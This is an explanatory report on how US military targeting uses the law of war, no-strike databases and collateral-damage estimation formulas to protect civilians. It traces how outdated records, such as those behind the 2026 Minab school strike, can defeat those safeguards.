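# How automated military targeting systems handle protected sites and civilian presence

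## What the law requires and how a target is produced

Military targeting is choosing what to attack in a war, when, and with which weapon. Armed forces have long used databases and staff procedures for this. They now also use decision-support systems, software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. Some of these systems use machine learning to identify vehicles or buildings in images, merge reports from many sensors, or list candidate targets. The person who approves a strike usually has only such records and images to judge what a building is for, what stands beside it, and how many civilians are probably inside.

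International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs targeting decisions. Its rules apply equally whether a planner's information comes from a scout, a paper file or a neural network.

### The rules on attack

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, warring parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

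Under Article 52, an object, such as a building, is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test depends on current circumstances, a barracks that the army has handed over to a school no longer qualifies, even if nobody has updated its database record. Separate rules, including the 1954 Hague Convention, give cultural property further protection.

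Attacking a lawful target can still be illegal. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the attacker can expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Writers with military experience explain in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, that the test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known, not on what the strike actually did. They call the judgement highly subjective because it compares two unlike things that are each hard to measure, and they think the rule on precautions protects civilians more in practice.

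Under that rule, Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. What is feasible depends partly on other demands. The Just Security article gives the example of a surveillance drone that could help verify a target but is needed more for another mission.

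Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider them one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is not being used for military action.

### What binds the United States and Israel

Neither country is a party to the Protocol, but both are bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as obligatory. The Just Security article treats the Protocol's main targeting rules as customary, in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to *Inside IDF Targeting*, a study of the Israel Defense Forces in the online journal Articles of War, both governments take the same view of most of these rules. Both are therefore bound by the rules on distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

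The rule is to presume that a person or object is civilian when there is doubt. Israel appears to accept this for objects. Arthur van Coller, comparing national manuals in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, quotes Israeli wording that a soldier should assume a doubtful object is not a military target. The American position has moved back and forth. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, the US delegation supported the presumption for persons but opposed it for objects because it thought this asked too much of a soldier risking his life. The provision on objects still passed, with 64 votes for, none against and 6 abstentions.

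Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* traces later American hostility to the presumption of civilian status to a misreading. In reviews of 1982 and 1985, the Joint Chiefs of Staff took the rule to require an attacker to have no doubt at all, a standard that hardly any target in a real war could meet. On the usual reading, enough information can rebut the presumption. The Department of Defense nonetheless wrote in its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, that customary law contained no such presumption. This fit poorly with American practice. In 1999 the United States had ratified a treaty on mines and booby traps that includes the presumption for objects, and a 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook told troops to consider persons and objects civilian when in doubt, as a matter of policy.

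The Department of Defense reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Its General Counsel at the time, Caroline Krass, announced in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the new text describes a legal duty to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. A new section on verification gives examples of feasible precautions, such as observing the target again and reviewing targets that commanders have already approved, at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives.

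Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, points out that the old text already barred attacks based on speculation alone, so a commander seems to need about the same evidence as before. Any gain would be psychological, because the analysis now starts from protection. The essay *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) opposes the change as a danger to civilians and troops alike. Other critics in van Coller's survey complain that the Manual does not specify how much information is needed to overcome the presumption.

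A more basic difficulty for automated targeting is that an old database record is also "available information". If the record lists a school as a barracks and nothing else in view contradicts it, the commander has no doubt to resolve, so the presumption does not apply. The duty to verify is then the only rule that could catch the mistake.

No later revision of the Manual seems to have appeared by December 2026, but the institutions around it have changed more. *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) accused Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening legal protections by removing senior military lawyers, replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that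 the United States was sending no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

### One target, from detection to damage assessment

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016) describes a six-phase targeting cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. American practice is broadly similar.

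First, a drone or satellite records lorries in the yard. An analyst may detect them unaided, or an image classifier may mark them on a platform such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and US forces use to combine intelligence feeds and plan strikes. The analyst then looks up the building in a database of foreign facilities and finds it listed as "barracks".

Intelligence staff then vet the target, drawing on all their sources to check that the building performs that function for the enemy. Validation comes next and includes the legal review. Staff ask whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when and how a force may fire), and whether the sources are accurate and credible. In the Israeli forces, military lawyers determine at this stage whether the proposed target qualifies as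 a military objective.

In NATO's sequence, nomination comes only at this stage. The air, land or naval command proposes the building for the joint target list, and staff rank it against other candidates. Software is well suited to both nomination and ranking. Some systems now generate candidates in bulk, and the machine's proposal then comes before the human checks.

Analysts begin the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects, during these steps and add detail once planners have a weapon in mind. They use software to model the weapon's effects and look for civilians and protected objects within its reach. If they find any, they model a different bomb, fuse or direction of attack to reduce the risk. They then express any remaining risk as the number of people they expect the strike to harm.

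The expected civilian harm from a strike affects who may approve it. NATO's governing council authorises a level of expected civilian harm for each operation. If a strike is expected to exceed that level, the commander has to ask the alliance's supreme commander and ultimately the council. The commander must still judge whether harm below that level would be acceptable given what the strike would achieve.

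Before a strike, the crew or targeting staff need positive identification, which in US usage means reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military objective. If a drone loses sight of a person, the crew must identify that person again. A building doesn't move, so a crew can confirm that they have the right coordinates without learning anything about who uses it.

Damage assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. Analysts estimate the physical destruction, then how much of its function the target has lost. In both estimates they assume the target was identified correctly, so they could record a collapsed school as a destroyed barracks unless somebody separately looked for civilian harm.

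Software can therefore act at nearly every stage, even where a person signs each decision. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that this changes the decision itself. According to the paper, systems produce more candidate targets in less time, and their interfaces hide where the data came from. Reviewers are prone to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking) and drift into approving what they see. The paper argues that people use the delays planners regard as friction to verify and question that output. It also raises the concern that a faster tempo will lower expectations of what precautions a reasonable commander could have taken. Its legal argument relies on press reports and the testimony of a former intelligence analyst, and it does not measure how reviewers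 behave. Its focus on time is still justified, since every duty in Article 57 takes time to perform.

### Planned and time-sensitive strikes

The time available depends on the type of target. Planned targeting, which NATO calls deliberate targeting, covers known targets that staff have scheduled for action or hold on call. Dynamic targeting covers those that staff find or select too late for that process. A time-sensitive target requires an immediate response because it endangers friendly forces, or soon will, or because it is a valuable and fleeting opportunity. Forces may strike it through either planned or dynamic targeting.

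A planned target can go through all the steps above over several days. In an urgent strike, a pilot, drone operator or ground controller may have to make a quick "field" estimate instead of the full one. The Just Security article acknowledges that civilians are at greatest risk when there is less time to deliberate. It adds that the careful procedures of recent decades developed during counter-insurgency campaigns, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of comparable strength.

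A planned strike, however, may rely on a file that is years old, while an urgent one usually relies on live observation. The extra time available for a planned strike protects civilians only if someone uses some of it to check the building again.

### Four ways to store protection in a computer

Planning software cannot act on legal protection until somebody has turned it into data. There are four common forms.

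The simplest way to record a protected site is an entry in a list, such as the US no-strike list. The computer checks whether the target matches an entry. The typical error is a missing entry, which is hard to notice because a search gives the same blank result for a building that an analyst has checked and cleared as for one that nobody has examined.

A protected site can also be marked as a zone on a map, such as an outline around a hospital, possibly with a margin. Software checks whether the aim point falls inside the outline or the weapon's radius overlaps it. The usual error is that the outline is in the wrong place. Its coordinates may be a street off, or it may still surround a site the hospital left two years ago.

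An image classifier is a program that has learned from example pictures to assign categories to images, normally with a confidence score. It can confuse one object with another, such as an ambulance with a lorry. A picture may also not show enough to tell two things apart, since a school and a barracks seen from above may both be long blocks around a yard. A classifier that has no category for schools will never report one, however good the image.

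Last, analysts estimate the number of people present from the type of building and the time of day, or from direct observation. A miscount looks as precise as a correct figure, and software will compare either with a limit in the same way.

### How an error of distinction empties the civilian count

A missing entry, a misplaced zone or a wrong label can lead planners to treat a civilian building as a military objective, which is a failure of distinction. The error then also distorts the proportionality assessment.

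Suppose the compound is a school with 200 pupils and teachers, six people live in houses within the bomb's reach, and, for simplicity, the bomb would kill everyone in range. If the record correctly lists a school, distinction rules out the attack before planners weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If the record lists a barracks, planners take the people inside for soldiers, count their deaths as military advantage, and estimate six civilian deaths. With a casualty ceiling of ten (the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is barred), the strike goes ahead, even though it would kill 206 civilians and bring no military advantage.

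Later precautions do not correct this, and some make it worse. A better blast model might change the estimate from six to five. A delayed fuse is a standard way to protect neighbours because the bomb explodes inside the target and the walls contain part of the blast. In this case, it would concentrate the explosion on the classrooms.

Counting civilians depends on identifying the target correctly, but the reverse is mostly not true. If planners correctly identify a barracks but miscount the families next door, they have made a proportionality error, and their identification of the barracks still holds. Counting can reveal a misidentified target only if someone watches who enters and leaves the target building itself, without assuming they are soldiers.

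## The US no-strike list and the database behind it

An American planner checking whether a building is a school or a barracks usually starts from a database record. For each country or area of operations, the US military keeps a no-strike list, which contains records of "no-strike entities", the places and objects that law or policy protects from attack. The fullest public account of the list is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon has since released. It covers who compiles the list and how sites are added or removed.

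The first version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), replaced separate 2007 documents on no-strike policy and estimating collateral damage. The 2015 text, version B, was revised after the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and during the campaign against Islamic State, and is no longer in force. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) dates version C to April 2018, and version D replaced version C in May 2021.

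Little is public about either successor. Defense Daily describes version C as classified. The only change reported so far is that the Pentagon dropped the civilian casualty cut-off value, a form of casualty ceiling, from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. No change to the no-strike list is publicly known, so version B remains the best guide, though some of its details are probably out of date.

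### Two categories of protected site

Under the instruction, a no-strike entity is something whose function is civilian or non-combatant. Commands may also protect a site for policy reasons, such as avoiding damage to relations with allies or the local population. Analysts sort facilities into two categories by sensitivity.

Category I, the more sensitive, has ten groups:

- embassies and other diplomatic property
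- religious, cultural and historical sites, including cemeteries
- property of bodies such as the United Nations and the Red Cross
- medical facilities, both civilian and military
- civilian schools, universities and nurseries
- refugee camps
- prisons and prisoner-of-war camps
- plants that could release toxic chemicals or other pollution if hit
- dams and dikes that hold back water from civilian areas
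- facilities on which the safety of astronauts depends

Category II takes in the other protected facilities, such as homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, power and water utilities, police stations, banks and food stores.

Planners have to consider both categories when they estimate the harm around a target. The main difference is that the core set of facility types every no-strike list must draw on comes almost entirely from Category I. Homes, hotels and markets are not in the core set, though a regional command can add them if the rules of engagement for an operation call for it. The law may therefore fully protect a block of flats that appears on no list, and software that treated every unlisted building as non-civilian would misclassify most of a city.

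Category II sites may also lose their protected status if they turn out to be dual-use, or if the military advantage outweighs the legal and policy concerns. The rule for keeping a Category I site on the list has similar wording, so the two categories differ in degree.

The wording is imprecise in both cases. Under Article 52, a bakery that contributes nothing to military action is not a military objective, even if destroying it would be useful. A staff officer who relied only on the instruction's sentence could miss this.

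### Who keeps the data

The list draws on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's authoritative record of foreign facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, runs the database, but several organizations maintain its data on protected sites.

| Body | What it maintains |
|---|---|
| DIA's Operational Environment Analysis Division | Data on religious, cultural, historical, educational, diplomatic, humanitarian, water and urban sites |
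| DIA's National Center for Medical Intelligence | Data on hospitals and other medical sites |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Satellite imagery, and the points and outlines that analysts draw from it |
| Regional combatant command | The no-strike list for its own area |

Central Command is the regional command for Iran and Iraq. Its commander approves the no-strike list and should appoint a single No-Strike Coordinator to manage it.

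The arrangement assigns each type of site to people who know it, but the specialists on schools, the imagery analysts and the officers who own the list work in three different organisations. A change that is obvious in a satellite image does not affect the list until someone passes it on. Bodies outside the Pentagon, such as the State Department and coalition partners, should report where they are operating, but the instruction does not bind them.

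### How a site gets onto the list

If an aid organisation opens a clinic in a town where US forces may soon fight, someone has to tell the military about it. Everyone involved in the process is responsible for identifying protected sites, and commands are to seek information from allies, other agencies and the host country. Much of this information arrives informally, by phone, fax, e-mail or personal visit.

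The next step is to nominate the clinic for protection. (A "target nomination", by contrast, is a proposal to attack a site.) An agency with access to MIDB submits the clinic through the database or a web portal. The aid organisation has no access, so it gives the details to a coordinator, who enters them. A good nomination includes the date, the name, the coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of the perimeter and, if known, the number of people at the site and their working hours.

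Analysts then develop the database entry, giving the clinic an identification number and a five-digit category code for its function. The code is 43420 for medical clinics and 49610 for primary and secondary schools. Analysts also record a centre point and the corners of the boundary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require these coordinates to be as accurate for a protected site as for a target, because planning software uses them to draw the site's outline. Coordinates taken from five-metre or ten-metre imagery are too imprecise for the automated tools.

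The nomination then goes to the office responsible for that type of facility, which verifies the category code. DIA also looks for database errors: coordinates that mark the middle of the city instead of the site, one site under several names or numbers, a number attached to the wrong name, or a wrong code. If the clinic is in danger, the command may list it before anyone has verified it. That seems right, because a mistaken entry is easier to correct than a strike on an unlisted clinic.

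Staff should consult lawyers, civil affairs officers and coalition liaison officers before the regional commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the list. Units receive the list mainly through MIDB, or by e-mail, web posting or message traffic if they are not connected to it. Battle-management systems can show the list as a map layer, which helps most with urgent targets, when staff have little time to search records.

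Before an attack, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list. The command must also check its target list for conflicts with the no-strike list whenever either list changes.

Much of the work of compiling a no-strike list is easy to automate. To make a first draft, an analyst queries MIDB for every record in a country with one of the core category codes. But the query returns only sites that someone has already coded as protected, so it misses a school coded as a barracks. Comparing the no-strike list with the target list will not expose the error either, because the school appears only on the target list.

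The instruction also sets the order in which analysts research places. If a target list already exists, they concentrate on the places it covers. If there is no target list or other designated area, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals and then to other cities in order of size. Towns of fewer than 20,000 people come last. This is a reasonable use of limited staff time, but the records for small places may be the thinnest when a target there comes up at short notice.

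### What a record can and cannot show

Each entry on the no-strike list must include at least the country, the identification number, a suffix that distinguishes different functions at one location, the record's status, the category code, the name, the coordinates and the method used to derive them. The required fields do not include the date of the site's last review, so a planner could not tell from those fields alone whether an analyst confirmed an entry last week or nobody has opened it for ten years. MIDB seems to hold some information of this kind, since it reportedly carried warnings in 2026 that records on Iranian targets needed updating.

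A record describes a place by one outline and one main function, as they stood when an analyst last worked on the record. If the outline encloses a whole military compound and the army later walls off one corner for a school, the coordinates will still be accurate and the function code will still fit most of the compound. The record will then cover two sites with opposite legal status, with no obvious error to show it.

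Something close to this happened at the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026. According to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Xinhua summary of CNN's reporting, satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base on the same grounds, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school.

The database format can represent such a compound. The instruction requires analysts to record a protected site on a military base as a separate facility with its own outline and code, so the base goes on the target list and the school goes on the no-strike list. One category code specifically covers monuments on military bases. Planners must also assume that such a site has a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. These rules apply only after somebody has noticed that the school is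 there.

Before a strike, the images behind a collateral damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the protected objects nearby. This condition is a weak safeguard, because there will also be no sign of change if nobody has been watching. According to a footnote, these limits set no standard for refreshing the database, so a planner can comply with the rule while using a recent photograph and a very old record. The photograph helps only if the analyst uses it to question what the target is, as well as to look for civilian buildings around it.

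The No-Strike Coordinator must conduct "frequent and routine" reviews of the list, but the instruction sets no interval. Reviewers may check only additions and deletions, on the grounds that earlier entries have already been verified. This saves work in a fast campaign, but it leaves no scheduled step for rechecking an existing entry, even if the site's use has changed or its code was wrong from the start.

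### Dual use and the loss of protection

A site's protection depends on how it is used, so it can end. In the instruction's example, a school loses its protected status when the enemy uses it to store weapons, and the regional commander or a designated officer may then approve an attack on it. The First Geneva Convention adds a safeguard for hospitals. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the enemy ignores it.

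The American test for a military target is broader than the treaty's in one respect. Under Article 52, an object must contribute to military action to be a target. The instruction protects sites that do not contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". A refinery whose exports pay soldiers' wages arguably sustains a war without contributing to military action, so it could be a target under the American wording but a civilian object under the treaty.

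Many sites serve both soldiers and civilians. The instruction's examples of these dual-use objects include power supply, fuel, national communications, media centres and factories. The commander has to determine the site's main function from current intelligence and decide whether the site has lost its protection. The rules of engagement then determine whether forces may attack it in that operation.

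Planners have to include civilians inside a dual-use site, such as civilian workers at a power station, in the casualty estimate. Labelling the site purely military could leave those workers out, like the pupils in the school listed as a barracks.

When a site loses protection, staff must change the data before a strike. They add a second record with a "hostile" category code and keep the original no-strike code in the database. For a dual-use object, they keep the civilian code and add a remark. The command then moves the site from the no-strike list to the target list and logs the date, time and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated officer may make this change, unless higher authority decides otherwise.

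There are two exceptions. Forces can attack first if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is time-sensitive, or if troops are taking fire from the site.

A building may thus have both a civilian code and a military one. Software must read both codes and the remarks to show the building's status correctly. If the site shows no sign of returning to its civilian function within 12 months, commands should work with analysts to delete the protected entry and leave only the military one. Analysts should keep the deleted entry under review. Periodic reviews of the site are also recommended but not required, and a year without signs of civilian use is poor evidence that it has ended if nobody has looked for them.

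All these steps apply to a protected site that becomes military. The instruction has no matching procedure for an originally military building that has become civilian, so the building has to be nominated like any newly discovered site. In practice, a targeting staff has a more pressing reason to update the record of a protected school it wants to strike than to find out that an old barracks now holds classrooms.

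NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine also separates a no-strike list from a restricted target list, which covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. French doctrine, published by the country's joint centre for military doctrine (CICDE, 2014), combines the basic rules of the law of war with a method for estimating collateral damage. Its foreword calls the method "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". The American instruction likewise treats the estimate as one input among several, so the commander remains responsible for the decision and for checking what the estimate is based on.

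### An old database and its late replacement

No-strike lists must be stored in MIDB, so its faults affect them too. Breaking Defense (2023) calls it a 1980s-era database, while *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says it is more than 20 years old. GAO found that MIDB could no longer meet demand. It had too little storage for all the information that forces needed, and it could not use machine learning or automation, so people had to update the records by hand.

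Of the database's defects, manual entry matters most for protected sites, because a country has thousands of schools and clinics, which open, close and move without any military event to draw an analyst's attention. Sharing the work is also hard. FedTech (2019) reported that MIDB did not let several partners work on one problem at the same time.

DIA began developing a replacement in 2018, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. It is supposed to take in far more data, including public information, and to automate much of the processing. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the agency's director at the time, compared it to a scouting report on an opposing team and promised that "we're going to update it every day", according to FedTech. The first of five planned modules, released in basic form in May 2020, covers infrastructure. Users asked for, among other features,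 a view of a facility's operating patterns over time to see what was normal there. This could be more useful than a better outline for telling a school from a barracks, since the two differ most in who comes and goes, and when.

GAO identified several risks in the plan. Under MIDB's rules, only certain organisations could write or change records in a given field. DIA wanted to let anyone in the defence intelligence community do so in MARS, and the auditors could not tell how it would check these records in good time. An imagery analyst who spots a playground could correct the record without waiting for another office, but someone else could just as easily introduce a mistake that hundreds of connected systems might pick up.

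Targeting tools draw on MIDB, and many would need changes to make full use of MARS. The Joint Staff put the cost of modernising three targeting systems at $155 million, though officials told GAO that the systems needed less than this to access the data MIDB already held. A targeting tool could therefore connect to MARS and still not show the planner the new kinds of information in it. GAO also judged the technology for the planned automation immature, and noted that analysts would need to understand how the algorithms had reached their results.

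The auditors' only formal recommendation was narrower than these concerns. They found that DIA had no comprehensive plan for involving future MARS users, and asked for one. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation. The plan settled how users would give their views but not who would check the records.

MARS then fell behind schedule. In November 2023, DIA's director expected it to be partly operational in spring 2024 and fully operational in 2025, according to Breaking Defense. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported the delay in October, when the system was still awaiting approval to run on the Pentagon's secret-level network. Officials later said MARS would be fully operational in early 2026, after which they would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence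 Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that MARS met that date. According to the Turkish news site Harici's summary of CNN's July 2026 reporting, the move to MARS is years behind schedule and official targeting data still depends on MIDB. The delay is worse because DIA had planned no significant upgrades to MIDB during the changeover. Other tools have been built around MIDB but not connected to it, and an analyst had reportedly noted the changes at Minab in one of them.

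The software's age is only part of the problem. CNN's anonymous sources said that both MIDB and MARS had flagged information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Other former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts' work. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, intelligence staff either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. The Pentagon had not published its investigation's findings by early July.

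Staffing may have made the backlog worse, though this is disputed. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that the no-strike list was widely known to be out of date and that updates stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office involved. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, denied reports that the command had only one person on the task but would not say how many it had. MARS can mark a record as old or flag a possible change in an image, but under the published rules a person still has to decide what the building is now and get the list changed before the strike.

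## How the US military estimates civilian casualties before a strike

A no-strike list records where protected sites are and what they are for, but a commander planning to attack something nearby also needs a forecast of how many civilians the weapon would hurt. US planners make this forecast with the collateral damage estimation method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in the same 2015 instruction as the no-strike rules. The method covers conventional bombs, missiles and artillery shells, and an analyst can apply it with software or printed tables.

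It centres on five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as a chemical store within the weapon's reach?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

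According to a footnote to the first question, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. But the estimating analyst is responsible only for confirming that someone else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The question was reworded in the 2015 text to make this clearer.

### The hazard radius

For each warhead, weapons specialists publish a hazard radius, formally the "collateral effects radius". It combines the distance at which the warhead is dangerous with the distance by which it may miss. The miss distance accounts for both the weapon's inaccuracy and uncertainty about the target's position. For each of these errors, specialists take the radius that covers 90 percent of cases, then combine the two radii as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres give a miss distance of √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

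The analyst draws the hazard radius around the aim point, or around the outline of the whole target, and looks for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. People outside the radius can still be wounded. In the first three levels of analysis, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If 30 people stood just outside it and each had a 9 percent chance, about three would be seriously wounded on average, but the estimate would not include them. The real risk is probably lower, because the specialists round the radii up and assume the least accurate guidance system.

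### Five levels of analysis

The analyst starts with the widest radius and narrows it by restricting the choice of weapon. At each of the first four levels, the result is "low" if no civilian object lies within the radius, and the analysis normally ends there. If one does, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to a more detailed level.

| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Condition for a "low" result |
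|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | No civilian object within the largest radius |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon, with either a single warhead or a cluster of small ones | No civilian object within the radius for that type |
| 3 | A specific warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuse | No civilian object within that warhead's radius |
| 4 | A specific warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target building | No civilian building close enough for the blast to damage its structure significantly |
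| 5 | The weapon chosen in the earlier steps | Estimated casualties no higher than the casualty ceiling |

Each restriction makes the strike safer for people nearby but may make it harder to carry out. A delayed fuse, for instance, may not produce the damage the commander wants, so the analyst has to work with the officer who chose the weapon.

Level 4 uses a different measure of danger, structural damage, because it assumes that civilians are indoors and that collapsing buildings are the main threat to them. The analysis moves to Level 5 if people are in a known outdoor place, such as a market or a stadium, if the target is dual-use or has human shields, or if planners cannot avoid hitting a chemical hazard.

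The quick "field" estimate for urgent strikes is usually given by voice. The instruction describes it as a degraded form of the method that normally excludes Level 4 analysis.

### What the method leaves out

The instruction lists what its method leaves out. The method assumes that every weapon works as designed, so it does not account for a failed guidance system. It also excludes secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel stored at the target, and people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. Proposed AI alerts for passers-by are meant to fill this last gap.

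The published radii assume soft soil and rolling ground, but the danger can extend much further on flat, open terrain. Forces have also seen debris thrown out by a blast cause significant harm, but the specialists had not measured its effects when the 2015 text appeared. Many guns that fire directly at a target, including the cannon on tanks and attack aircraft, need no formal estimate, although the law of war still applies to them.

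Most of these omissions make the estimate too low, while the rounded-up radii and some of the counting rules below make it too high. It is impossible to tell from the instruction alone which effect is larger.

### The casualty formula

At Level 5, the analyst counts people by floor space. For each affected building:

**Casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

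To find the affected floor area, the analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors, then multiplies the result by the fraction of the building inside the hazard radius, estimated in steps of 5 percent. A population density table gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet, with separate figures for day, night and special events.

The casualty factor is the share of those people the analyst expects the strike to harm. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. For people outdoors, it is always 1.0. The analyst leaves out any building that something else shields from the weapon's effects.

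The analyst then adds up the casualty estimates for the buildings, includes any human shields and expected victims of a chemical release or flood, and rounds up. The worksheet gives one total for each period and does not separate deaths from injuries.

Because the formula uses only two casualty factors, a small change in the plan can have a large effect on the estimate. If a planner moves the aim point a few metres so that a crowded building no longer touches the inner half of the radius, the estimate for that building falls by three quarters or more, though the actual danger may change much less. Moving the aim point is an approved and often good way to protect civilians, but the formula can exaggerate its benefit.

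Large dual-use buildings have a percentage rule, new in the 2015 text. The analyst counts only the part of the building inside the hazard radius, and applies a casualty factor of 1.0 to everyone there. Suppose a factory makes both civilian and military goods, has 200,000 square feet of floor space and holds two people per 1,000 square feet. If 30 percent of it lies within the radius, the estimate is 60 × 2 × 1.0 = 120 casualties. Counting the whole factory would give 400. (All these figures are invented.)

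The rule treats those people as civilians unless intelligence shows otherwise, and it uses the wider radius for an unburied explosion even if the bomb has a delayed fuse. Both choices are cautious, but the rule could still leave out workers at the far end of the factory if a fire or second explosion spread through it.

### One building, three estimates

Suppose a two-storey building stands beside a lawful target, entirely within the hazard radius. Each floor measures 100 by 100 feet, for a total of 20,000 square feet. All the numbers in this example are invented.

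| How the analyst treats the building | People per 1,000 square feet | Estimate if part of it is in the inner half | Estimate if all of it is in the outer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse by day | 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| School in session | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| School at night | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose part of the building is in the inner half and the casualty ceiling is 10. If the analyst treats the building as a warehouse, the estimate is 10, equal to the ceiling, and the result is "low". If the analyst treats it as a school, the estimate is 200 during the day but well below 10 at night. Under the instruction, the strike still counts as "low", with the restriction "Night attack only".

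If a record lists the school as a warehouse, that restriction no longer applies and the estimate leaves out 190 people. The strike could then take place in the middle of a lesson, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Even if the school is labeled correctly, the night estimate is still two when 300 displaced people are sleeping in the classrooms.

### Where the density figures come from

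The density table in the published instruction is blank. Each regional command is responsible for its own figures, and can work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to set priorities for new ones. The laboratory's Population Density Tables project estimates occupancy for more than 50 types of building in every country. Access requires a US government account, so outsiders cannot check the figures that planners use.

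Hardly anyone publishes the number of people per 1,000 square feet of a building, so researchers estimate it from other information. For a school, they start with enrolment, adjust for attendance, add the staff and divide by the floor area. For a museum, they multiply annual visitors by the length of a visit, then divide by annual opening hours. In another invented example, a museum that is open 3,000 hours a year and has 300,000 annual visitors who each stay two hours would have about 200 visitors inside at any moment. The sources include censuses, surveys, official statistics and company websites, and researchers fill gaps with data from similar buildings.

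The researchers combine this evidence with expert knowledge using Bayesian statistics. A baseline estimate gives a range of possible densities with a probability for each, and every new observation shifts and usually narrows the range. For schools in Tokyo, the baseline allowed up to 200 people per 1,000 square feet. Data from a single school cut the upper limit to 20, and most of the remaining improvement came from the first ten of the 68 schools they eventually used.

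The tables report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as low, middle and high densities, with a range of uncertainty around each. For hospitals in the Philippines, the middle daytime figure was between 3.39 and 3.81 people per 1,000 square feet. That narrow range reflects uncertainty about the middle value, and individual hospitals can differ from that value by far more.

For the Tokyo schools, the middle density was about 1 person per 1,000 square feet and the high one about 15. At those densities, a 20,000-square-foot school would hold about 20 people or 300. The planner's worksheet takes only one density per period, so the casualty estimate leaves out the uncertainty Oak Ridge calculated. The instruction describes its densities as standard maximums, which suggests that planners should use high values, but the percentile they enter is not publicly known.

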